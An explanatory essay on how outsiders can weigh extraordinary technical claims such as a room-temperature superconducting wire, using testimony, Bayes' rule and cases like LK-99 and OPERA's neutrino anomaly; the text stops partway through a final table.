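# How to judge extraordinary technical claims from unverified sources

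## What makes a technical claim hard for an outsider to check?

Judging a technical claim from an unverified source means deciding how far to believe a statement about science or engineering when nobody independent has established how reliable its author is. Investors, journalists, officials and patients all have to do this, usually without the training or instruments to check the claim directly. Philosophers treat it as a problem of testimony, which concerns when another person's word gives good reason for belief, and probability theory offers a way to weigh whatever evidence there is. The hardest cases are extraordinary claims, which a large body of existing evidence makes very improbable. Being new or surprising is not enough to make a claim extraordinary, a distinction that Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces to David Hume's eighteenth-century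 essay on miracles.

In an invented case, the wire claim, an unknown inventor announces that he has made a wire that superconducts at room temperature. He holds a patent and has posted a paper full of specialist terms. Two people with doctorates support him, three specialists doubt him, and he has no sample to show.

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, so none of the current's energy turns into heat. Magnetic resonance scanners and particle accelerators already use superconductors, but the known ones need severe cold, enormous pressure or both. A wire that needed neither could transform power grids, energy storage and electric vehicles, which Irving (2026) lists as uses in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*. The record at ordinary pressure is 151 kelvin (−122 °C), reached by squeezing a copper-oxide crystal and then releasing the pressure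 very fast (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*). The previous record, 133 kelvin, had stood since 1993.

### Why direct checking fails

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) explains why a layman usually cannot check something like the wire claim himself. He has not done the inquiry behind an expert's belief and may lack the talent ever to do it. He often cannot judge whether the expert's evidence is good, and he may not understand it at all. Hardwig, a philosopher, used himself as an example. After struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he doubted that any amount of effort would let him understand the evidence for relativity.

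Checking a technical claim can require very narrow training. In July 2023 a team at a Seoul start-up claimed that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C. Their evidence included a tenfold drop in resistivity at 104.8 °C. Dan Garisto reported in *Nature* that August that the chemist Prashant Jain recognised this temperature. Jain specialises in copper sulfide, which changes its structure at about that temperature and then conducts far better. The Korean team had reported copper sulfide as an impurity in its own sample but had missed the connection. A reader without Jain's background would see a sharp fall in resistance, as expected of a superconductor. Most physicists are outsiders here too, which fits Hardwig's remark that an expert is often a layman within his own field.

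Training doesn't help a reader check a claim if the claimant withholds the material or the data. In Science News' *A controversial room-temperature superconductor result has now been retracted* (2023), the physicist Jorge Hirsch recalls telling Ranga Dias, who had announced room-temperature superconductors, and Dias's university that researchers must release their underlying data. They ignored him. Data are often unavailable even when there is no scandal. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested published work in the social and behavioural sciences. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers they assessed. Researchers who promise to share their data often don't. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica,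 Bojčić and Puljak wrote to researchers whose papers promised data on request. According to the Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, 93% of the 1,792 declined or never answered, and 6.8% sent the data. Because honest researchers so often fail to share, an outsider who is refused data cannot check the claim and learns little about why the data were withheld.

Cost can also make a claim hard to check. Hardwig described a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, from one in a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. It took about 50 person-years to build and improve the equipment and perhaps 50 more to collect the data, and one of the five groups that analysed the results spent about 60. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig observed that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless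 the result matters and something about it looks fishy. If nobody has published a refutation, that may therefore be only because nobody thought a test worth the money.

A claim about a wire is much easier to check if a sample exists. Anyone with a modest electronics bench can measure the resistance of a finished wire at room temperature. Without the wire, a sceptic has to make one from the inventor's description, and if it fails, either the claim is false or the copy was made badly. Hardwig quoted the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who wrote that an amateur who borrowed a laboratory and contradicted an established result could rightly assume that the mistake was his own.

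Some claims are too vague for any test to count against them. Someone who claims that "the wire exhibits superconducting behaviour under suitable conditions" can dismiss every negative result by saying the conditions were unsuitable. The LK-99 team, to its credit, published a composition, a recipe, a pressure and a temperature. That precision let Jain connect the signal to copper sulfide, and it let dozens of groups attempt a replication within weeks. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made one sample with 5% copper sulfide and another with 70%. Only the second showed the sudden drop, and they attributed the supposed superconducting transition to the impurity (Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2023). A team at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators, so the claim was false.

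### Several claims in one announcement

The statement "I have made a room-temperature superconducting wire" combines at least four claims: that superconductivity can occur under those conditions, that this particular wire shows it, that a factory could produce the wire in useful lengths, and that the product would be cheap enough to buy. Each needs different evidence. Physical theory and experiments on other materials help show whether the effect is possible, and measurements on the inventor's own wire help show whether he has produced it. Showing that a factory could make the wire requires long samples and consistent batches, and showing that it would be cheap enough requires evidence of costs that somebody has paid.

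A material can be a real superconductor and still be far from usable in a cable. The crystals that Deng and colleagues used were about a tenth of a millimetre across, and when they warmed one to room temperature, its transition temperature fell from 147 to 143 kelvin. In *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* (Lee, 2026), Zi-Kui Liu, a materials scientist at Pennsylvania State University, said a useful material must also be stable near ordinary pressure, carry large currents and magnetic fields, withstand handling, and be manufacturable at a price somebody will pay. He knew of none that met all these requirements.

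Splitting a claim into parts also helps listeners, who can easily overestimate the chance that the whole claim is true. The probability that every part is true is the probability of the first part, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a listener gives each of the four parts an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold. Each part seems likely, but the probability that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Some failures also matter more than others. If the effect does not exist, the parts that depend on it fail too, whereas a wire that turned out to be far too expensive would still be a great discovery.

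### Possible, probable, worth investigating

Arguments about extraordinary claims often go wrong because one side argues that something is possible while the other argues that it is improbable. Room-temperature superconductivity is possible. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, observed it in thirteen experimental runs on a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen, with transitions starting at temperatures as high as 298 kelvin, or 25 °C. They needed pressures of at least 195 gigapascals, nearly two million times atmospheric pressure at sea level. Their result doesn't rule out a material that would do the same at ordinary pressure, but it doesn't make any particular announcement of one likely. Hanyu Liu, a member of the team, told Lee that a room-temperature superconductor at ordinary pressure is unlikely to reach consumer electronics in the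 next 10 to 15 years.

Whether a claim deserves investigation depends on how probable it is, what a test would cost, and what a true result would be worth, so an improbable claim can easily deserve it. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but as Deming points out, he also held that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued". Sagan insisted that the burden of proof lies with the person who proposes the claim.

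Deng and colleagues claimed a record of 151 kelvin for their superconductor. One crystal also gave a signal like superconductivity at 172 kelvin, but the signal vanished on the next cooling, and no attempt to reproduce it succeeded. They reported that signal as unresolved and said it needed more work.

### Error, self-deception and fraud

A false claim can come from error, self-deception or lying. LK-99 looks like error, because an impurity produced a signal like the expected one and the team misread it. In self-deception, hoping for a result affects what the observer notices and which readings he throws away. The chemist Irving Langmuir described such cases in his lecture *Colloquium on Pathological Science* (1953). One was N-rays, a form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot believed he had discovered but his critics could not find. In the passage reproduced by The Skeptic's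 Dictionary, Langmuir stressed that there was "no dishonesty involved." Subjective effects and wishful thinking had misled the researchers, sometimes for 15 or 20 years and across hundreds of papers.

Fraud means the claimant knows the evidence is false. The obvious example in this field is the Dias affair. *Nature* retracted his paper on a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen in November 2023, after eight of its eleven authors said it misrepresented the materials, the measurements and the data processing. Dias denied misconduct. In 2024 the Indian newspaper The Hindu reported that an investigation commissioned by his university had found data fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

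The available numbers suggest that many false claims arise without fraud, although memorable cases like that one can give the opposite impression. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, an anonymous Dutch survey of 6,813 researchers, estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified data in the previous three years. Its randomised method of questioning hid each person's answer, which made misconduct safer to admit. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) found that only 0.2 to 0.3% of respondents reported fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so the true rate is evidently hard to pin down. Even the Dutch rates are far lower than the rate at which published findings fail to replicate. In the SCORE programme, about half of the 164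 papers that researchers tried to replicate did not hold up. The comparison is rough, since the surveys count people and SCORE counts papers, and a failed replication does not prove the original false. Still, it suggests that many failures have honest causes. In the Dutch survey, 51.3% of respondents frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice, a category that covers conduct short of outright misconduct.

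Selection effects also make claims hard to judge, because the public hears only from people who think they have found something. Suppose 10,000 laboratories and garages try unusual materials, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting an artefact that looks like a breakthrough. About ten will sincerely announce a discovery, and the other 9,990 will announce nothing. An inventor's evident honesty is therefore weak evidence for his claim, and a reader can doubt the claim without accusing him of dishonesty. However, fraud may well be more common among people who are raising money on the strength of an announcement than among employed academics.

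### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Since direct checking so often fails, an outsider has to work from indirect signs, and Bayes' rule states how much any sign should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. In this form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds express the prior probability, which is how probable the claim is before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds. This rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a claim given some evidence is the probability of the evidence given the claim, times the prior probability of the claim, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.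 When this expression is divided by the same expression for the claim being false, the overall probability of the evidence cancels.

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off at night in a house that has a fire on one night in 10,000. The alarm sounds on 95% of nights with a fire and, because of toast or a failing battery, on 1% of nights without one. The prior odds of a fire are 1 to 9,999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.01, or 95. Multiplying them gives odds of 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105, so the probability of a fire is just under 1%. Equivalently, in 10,000 nights the alarm sounds about 100 times without a fire and about once with one.

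The alarm is good evidence because it multiplies the odds of a fire by 95, but a fire remains improbable. A sensible person still gets out of bed to look, because looking takes a minute and a missed fire could kill someone.

Suppose a neighbour then phones to say she can see flames, and that such a call is 5,000 times more likely if there is a fire than if there is not. Multiplying the odds by 5,000 gives 475,000 to 9,999, or about 48 to 1, a probability of 98%. We can multiply by 5,000 only because she saw the flames herself. If she had called only because she heard the alarm, her call would be as likely after a false alarm as after a real one, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would not change the odds.

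Hardwig would have objected to calling some signs of a source's reliability evidence for its claim. On his account, a layman's reasons for trusting an expert show that the expert knows what he is talking about but do not help establish the claim itself. Under Bayes' rule, however, a doctorate, a patent or a refusal to share data is evidence about the claim to the extent that its likelihood ratio differs from 1. For some of them, the difference may be slight.

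The usual starting point for a prior is the base rate, the share of claims of the same kind that have turned out to be true. Deciding which claims are of the same kind takes judgement. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE paper, gives a replication success rate of 55.1% for 274 individual claims and 49% when counted by paper. Neither figure applies to announcements of room-temperature superconductors, where the relevant class includes LK-99 and Dias's lutetium compound. Priors also depend on what a person has seen. Deming imagines someone who has spent his whole life in the tropics and hears for the first time that water can turn solid. He would reasonably find the claim extraordinary, although it is true.

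Readers who start with different priors can come to agree as evidence accumulates. If one reader starts at odds of 1 to 10 and another at 1 to 1,000, a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 moves them to 10 to 1 and 1 to 10, so only the first believes the claim. A second, independent piece of the same strength moves them to 1,000 to 1 and 10 to 1, and both believe it.

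## How much evidence does an extraordinary claim need?

The best-known answer is the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", often called the Sagan standard. The maxim doesn't specify an amount, so applying it requires a definition of "extraordinary" and a way to measure the strength of evidence. Philosophers and mathematicians were arguing about both long before Sagan.

### From Hume to Sagan

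The idea is older than its famous wording. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) dates one version to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". Hume defended the idea in "Of Miracles" (1748). He defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature and argued that the uniform experience supporting those laws counts against any witness who reports an exception. He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its "falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. A listener should therefore ask whether it is more likely that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken.

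The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace restated the principle in terms of probability in 1814. His example of an extraordinary event was drawing the only black ball from an urn whose other 999,999 balls were white. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in a letter to *Parapsychology Review* that "an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof", and he later said he had coined the phrase. The earliest use of Sagan's version that Mullins found for *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence* (2015) is in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Sagan repeated it in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and his television series *Cosmos* (1980). He had replaced "proof" with "evidence", which Deming considers an improvement because no empirical science can prove anything with certainty, so nobody could meet Truzzi's demand.

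### What counts as extraordinary

Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Truzzi defined it as "unexpected", so whether a claim is extraordinary depends on what a person already expects. Deming, who follows Hume, holds that extraordinary evidence is a very large number of observations, enough to outweigh those that contradict the claim. Hume's example was a piece of lead that hangs in the air when released. Deming writes that if people have watched lead fall a million times, establishing the claim would take a million and one observations of lead staying up.

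Deming complains that scientists use the maxim against ideas that are merely new. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused sudden cooling. They pointed to sediment of that age containing iridium, tiny spheres of glass and carbon, and signs of widespread fire. Two other geologists called this an extraordinary claim and warned that taking "spectacular stories" seriously would use up scientific credibility. Deming objects that significant evidence supported the proposal and that considering alternative theories is part of science.

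His definition guards against that misuse, but he applies it too strictly. He says that a claim to have produced heat by cold fusion, meaning nuclear fusion at around room temperature, is not extraordinary, because earlier failures would count against it only if they matched the new experiment in every respect. If one parameter has changed, he scores the evidence as one to zero in favour. By that standard hardly any invention could be extraordinary, since even the builder of a perpetual-motion machine can arrange the magnets in a way nobody has tried. Counting observations is also a poor way to weigh them, because one careful measurement can be worth more than a thousand casual sightings.

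### The maxim in numbers

Bayes' rule avoids both problems. In its terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior probability, given everything already known, including theory. Extraordinary evidence is evidence with a likelihood ratio high enough to make up for that low prior. The Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* defines the terms in much the same way.

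Suppose a claim is as improbable as the night-time fire, with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and a test supports 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99 and raises the claim's probability to just under 1%, as the smoke alarm did for the fire. To reach even odds, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 9,999, about a hundred times that of this test.

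| Prior probability of the claim | Probability after one positive result from the 99% test | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Likelihood ratio needed for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98% | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0099% | 999,999 | 98,999,901 |

Making the test more sensitive would hardly help. If it detected every true claim instead of 99% of them, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 99 to 100. Cutting its false positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would raise the ratio to 9,900. When a claim is improbable, the most useful thing to know about a test is how often it would give a positive result if the claim were false.

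Repeating the test can also supply the missing evidence, provided the repeats are independent. Two positive results from the 99% test bring the 1-in-10,000 claim almost to even odds, and a third brings it to about 99%. Price, who had published his friend Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, used its results in a 1767 dissertation to make a similar point against Hume. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (Stigler, 2013), Price argued that Hume had underestimated how far the fallible reports of several independent witnesses can together outweigh a great improbability.

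A witness's overall reliability can be a poor guide to a single report. Weinberg, in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, imagines an employee, Homer, who is late 1,000 times, 980 times because of traffic and 20 times because aliens abducted him. Homer gives the true reason 95% of the time. He blames aliens 68 times, and 19 of those excuses are true. So his excuse is true 28% of the time when he blames aliens and more than 99% of the time when he blames traffic.

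### Lottery numbers and miracle devices

Another of Price's objections to Hume was that people rightly believe a newspaper that reports a winning lottery number, although that number had a tiny chance of winning. Reppert similarly argues that if we took Hume's theory literally, we would have to disbelieve the *Arizona Republic* when it reported a lottery winner, because the paper makes mistakes more often than any given person wins.

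McGrew's *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* uses likelihood ratios to show why the newspaper deserves belief. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and a witness who tells the truth 75% of the time says that ticket 1 won. If ticket 1 did win, the probability of that report is 0.75. If another ticket won, the witness reports falsely with probability 0.25, but he could name any of 99 false numbers and we have no reason to think he favours ticket 1, so the probability that he names it is 0.25 divided by 99, or 1 in 396. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75 × 396 = 297. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 297 gives 3 to 1, so ticket 1 is now 75% probable, the same as the witness's reliability.

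If a newspaper reports the winning lottery number correctly 99% of the time, the number it prints is 99% likely to be the winner, however many tickets there are. Adding tickets makes each number less likely to win, but it also makes a mistaken newspaper less likely to print that particular number, and the two effects cancel.

Laplace considered a witness who reports that somebody drew the one black ball from among a million, the rest white. If the witness is right 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 99, because a mistaken witness who saw a white ball can only say it was black. The chance that the ball really was black is then about 1 in 10,000. If the balls were numbered from one to a million instead, the same witness's report of a number would be 99% likely to be true. Each number is as improbable as the black ball, but a mistaken witness would be very unlikely to name that particular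 number, so the two improbabilities roughly cancel.

A miracle device is like the black ball. An inventor who is mistaken or lying about a machine that doesn't work will usually say that it works, and the device's low prior probability does not make such false reports rarer. If one in a hundred builders of failed machines announces success, an announcement has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, whether the device is mildly surprising or contradicts established physics. The same can be true of a lottery. If one loser in 10,000 would tell a friend, as a joke or a lie, that he had won, then his claim to have won a million-ticket lottery is only about 1% probable, although a newspaper's report that his number had won would be credible.

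Specific detail can still support an inventor's claim if it comes from independent sources. Two laboratories that do not communicate and share no source of error are unlikely to report the same unusual temperature by chance.

McGrew uses the same reasoning to explain why an implausible report can count against a witness and still support what he says. Suppose a second witness, also right 75% of the time and unaware of the first, says that ticket 2 won. After the first report, the probability that ticket 2 had won was 1 in 396. The second report raises it to about 43%, and the probability that the second witness is right falls from 75% to the same 43%.

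Price's lottery shows that a very low prior alone does not justify rejecting testimony. Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) concludes that an adequate theory of knowledge must let evidence establish a UFO landing or a resurrection in principle, but should give such events little credibility in most actual cases, and perhaps in all. His earlier *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* argues that probability theory clarifies Hume's argument but does not support his claim that no testimony can establish a miracle. Millican's *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013) calls Earman's treatment of Hume "abusive and merciless". Whatever Hume meant, the comparison he recommended is sound if the listener asks how probable this particular false report was.

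### Is ordinary evidence enough?

In *Carl Sagan was wrong*, McMahon argues that some extraordinary claims need only ordinary evidence. His example is the claim that every minute, everyone inhales a few molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. A textbook and some arithmetic are enough to establish it. A breath contains about ten thousand billion billion molecules, and the atmosphere holds about the same number of breaths, so once Caesar's molecules had spread evenly, each breath of air contained about one of them. Most of those molecules are still there because nitrogen stays in the air for a very long time.

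The Bayesian reading supports his view of this case. Someone who knows the number of molecules in a breath and the volume of the atmosphere has nearly everything needed to derive the conclusion, so its probability was high all along. The claim is astonishing because it defies the listener's intuitions. In a 2020 book chapter with the same title as Deming's article, McMahon accepts the maxim for claims known to be highly improbable or contrary to well-supported science, but rejects it for claims that are merely amazing or bizarre.

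Ordinary evidence can also add up to an extraordinary likelihood ratio, as the three 99% tests did. McMahon, Deming and the Bayesians can all accept that, but Deming disagrees with the others about theory. He counts only earlier trials under identical conditions against a claim, whereas McMahon also counts well-supported science. McMahon is right, because energy conservation has passed tests in so many different kinds of system that evidence that a new kind of machine violates it has to outweigh all of them.

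### The ceiling set by hidden faults

A single experiment can supply only so much evidence, however precise it is, because the experiment itself may be faulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the general problem for reports on unlikely catastrophes. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

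P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The first term is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case. Ord and colleagues suppose a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times higher than the report's figure of one in a billion.

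If anything, they assumed too few flaws. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors. Long arguments are especially likely to contain a mistake. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, took around 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

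The formula also limits how strong the evidence for an extraordinary claim can be. Let X now mean a positive result when the claim is false, and let A mean "the apparatus and analysis are sound". The first term is the chance of a statistical fluke, which more data can make as small as we like. The second is the chance of a hidden fault that produces the same result, which more data from the same apparatus does not reduce. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000.

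In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light, by about 25 parts in a million. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock, and these had travelled 730 km from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. According to CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011), more than 15,000 of them arrived on average 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4. The combined error is about 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard errors from zero, or "six sigma". If the estimated errors are complete and follow a bell curve, chance would produce an early arrival this large about once in a billion tries.

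That figure doesn't account for errors missing from the estimate. Suppose faster-than-light neutrinos had a prior probability of one in a million. A likelihood ratio of a billion would then give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in their favour. But if there were also a 1-in-100 chance of an undetected timing fault, and a 1-in-10 chance that such a fault would produce an anomaly like this one, the likelihood ratio would fall to about 1,000 and the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 against.

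The OPERA team looked for an instrumental cause for many months before going public, and it asked other physicists to scrutinize the result and make independent measurements. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* describes the tests that followed. In November 2011 OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles, and some 20 neutrinos again arrived early. The short pulses ruled out one source of error, but the measured arrival times still depended on the same clock. In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, reported seven neutrinos traveling at the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence about the neutrinos' speed than OPERA's 15,000, because a fault in OPERA's clock could not have affected them.

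The fault was a badly connected cable, an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) explains that the bad connection let too little light through. The electronics registered each timing pulse about 73 nanoseconds late, so the detector's clock lagged and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. The master clock's oscillator also ran slightly fast, which caused a smaller error in the opposite direction. After corrections for both errors, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, so their speed was consistent with that of light.

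The team could date the fault using particles from cosmic rays, which had for years passed through OPERA and then a neighbouring detector, LVD. The difference between the times the two detectors recorded jumped around August 2008 and returned to its earlier value in December 2011, when a technician reconnected the fibre.

### Choosing a prior

OPERA's physicists could base their prior on a century of tests of relativity. For most claims, the prior comes from a base rate, which depends on the reference class, the group of earlier claims chosen for comparison. The inventor's wire belongs to several such classes. No announcement of a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure has held up, but many announcements of new superconductors in general have. An enthusiast can therefore cite the larger class and a sceptic the smaller one without either miscounting.

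Deming's remark that "a stone is not an airplane" suggests a way to choose a reference class. Stones fall, but an airplane has wings and an engine, which affect whether it falls. There is good reason to take a claim out of a reference class if it differs from the other members in a way that bears on why they failed. If two independent laboratories had measured the wire's resistance, that would be such a difference, because earlier announcements failed through impurities and bad data. But a perpetual-motion machine with a new shape still belongs with the earlier failures, because energy conservation holds for every shape.

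A narrow class is usually more relevant, but it may contain few cases. Suppose 20 announcements like the inventor's have failed and none has succeeded. The observed success rate is zero, but a prior of zero would be a mistake because no evidence could ever raise it. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The rule assumes at the start that every possible success rate is equally likely, so its estimate is too high for claims that also contradict established theory.

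However, a theoretical argument that a claim is impossible may itself be wrong. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues note that he didn't know about radioactive decay, which heats the interior.

When two defensible classes give very different priors, a reader can work through the evidence with both. Suppose one gives a prior of 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 2,000. The table shows how likely the claim becomes for each prior and three strengths of evidence.

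| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Probability from a prior of 1 in 20 | Probability from a prior of 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 84% | 4.7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The choice between the two classes matters only when the evidence is moderately strong, because weak evidence leaves the claim improbable on either prior and very strong evidence makes it probable on both. Someone who finds both classes equally suitable can average the two priors, which gives about 1 in 40, but the average hides a disagreement that another independent test might resolve. Stating the background assumptions behind each prior, as The Secular Frontier recommends, at least shows where the disagreement lies.

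Evidence used to choose the reference class should not be counted again. If the prior comes from announcements by unknown inventors who had no sample to show, it already accounts for the missing sample, so the lack of one is not a further reason for doubt.

Some claims have no useful reference class. In April 2025 a paper reported a possible signature of life in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b, though the researchers were not ready to say they had found life, as Astronomy's *How much evidence do scientists need to claim they've found alien life?* notes. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, but astronomers have examined too few places closely to infer much about how common it is. A reader who cannot defend a particular prior can still ask how often lifeless chemistry, or a mistake in the analysis, would produce the same signal.

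## Why is a claim often cheaper to make than to refute, and when is it the other way round?

Checking a claim often takes far more time and money than making it. OPERA's physicists searched for many months before they found one badly connected fibre, whereas the inventor of the wire could write his announcement in an afternoon.

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, he had been reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman just before he watched the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on television. The remark, now called Brandolini's law, spread after somebody tweeted a photograph of his slide at a May 2014 conference.

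Brandolini's "law" is an adage, and he had not measured the order of magnitude, or factor of ten, that it mentions. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* treats it as a general observation with exceptions and suggests a weaker version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. The ratio varies with the kind of claim, and some claims take much less effort to check than to make.

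### Why refuting takes longer

Someone who makes a false claim only has to make it plausible, while a critic has to find the error, show that the conclusion depends on it, and then respond to the claimant's replies.

Suppose the inventor publishes a graph on which his wire's resistance falls to zero at 20 °C. A critic spends a week working out that the meter could not register anything below a thousandth of an ohm, so a short piece of ordinary copper would also have read zero. The inventor replies that a better meter gave the same result. The critic asks for the wire, and he says it has since degraded. She makes her own from his recipe, and he says she cooled it too quickly. Each reply takes him a minute to make and takes her days or weeks to answer, and this can go on as long as he can think of new replies.

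Sincere claims can also take more work to refute than to make. The LK-99 team believed its own paper, but settling the matter still took a copper sulfide specialist, dozens of replication attempts and a set of pure crystals.

### Is one decisive error enough?

The writer Elliot Temple, who calls his philosophy Critical Fallibilism, thinks Brandolini had the asymmetry backwards. *Brandolini's Law*, a glossary entry that summarises Temple's view, argues that criticism is generally easier than creation because one decisive error refutes an idea, however much work went into it. Temple blames the opposite intuition on a habit of scoring arguments by points. If each supporting point adds to an idea's score, a critic seems to need enough objections to cancel them all, whereas Temple thinks one decisive objection is enough.

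Part of the disagreement is about what "creating" means, so Temple and Brandolini can both be right. Temple compares criticism with producing a good idea, which is usually hard, while Brandolini was comparing it with producing nonsense.

Temple's argument works best when the claim is precise. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to a fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted him with a single line of arithmetic: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. They needed a computer search to find it, but anyone with a calculator can confirm it, and there is no possible counterargument. A critic can refute a claim just as efficiently with a general principle. A critic who shows that a machine would have to put out more energy than it takes in doesn't have to find the inventor's specific mistake.

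Finding an error in an argument is a weaker refutation than finding a counterexample, because the conclusion may be true for some other reason. When Jain explained LK-99's drop in resistance, he only removed a reason for believing the claim, whereas the tests on pure crystals refuted it. Temple's argument also doesn't account for the work of finding the decisive error, or of persuading an audience that it is decisive, which is hard when outsiders cannot follow the objection and see only two people disagreeing.

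### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model helps to decide which claims deserve a check. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, V the value of learning that it is true, and c the cost of checking. Assume that people ignore unchecked claims, so that a false one does no harm, and that a check always gives the right answer. Then a check is worthwhile only if

p × V > c.

Suppose a working room-temperature superconducting wire would be worth $10 billion, and making a copy from the inventor's recipe would cost $50,000. If the claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, the expected value of checking it is $1 million, so the check is worthwhile. At 1 in a million, the expected value is only $10,000, and the check isn't worth its cost. But if the inventor hands over a sample that a technician can measure for $100, checking is worthwhile even at those odds. Someone who wants attention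 for an improbable claim can therefore do more by making it cheaper to check than by arguing that it is probable.

The formula treats each claim separately, but most checkers have a fixed number of hours. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a month. In a normal month it receives 40, of which 6 are true, and it finds all 6. Then writing a report comes to take almost no effort, and 400 arrive each month, of which 10 are true. If the team picks 50 at random, it finds 1.25 true reports a month on average, about a fifth as many as before.

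People usually respond with a crude filter, such as rejecting reports that lack a working demonstration or come from unknown people. The table shows the expected results for two filters. One rejects 90% of false reports and 20% of true ones, while the stricter one rejects 99% of false reports and 50% of true ones.

| Reports a month | True reports among them | Filter | Reports the team checks | True reports it finds |
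|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | none | 40 | 6 |
| 400 | 10 | none | 50 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 10 | rejects 90% of false, 20% of true | 47 | 8 |
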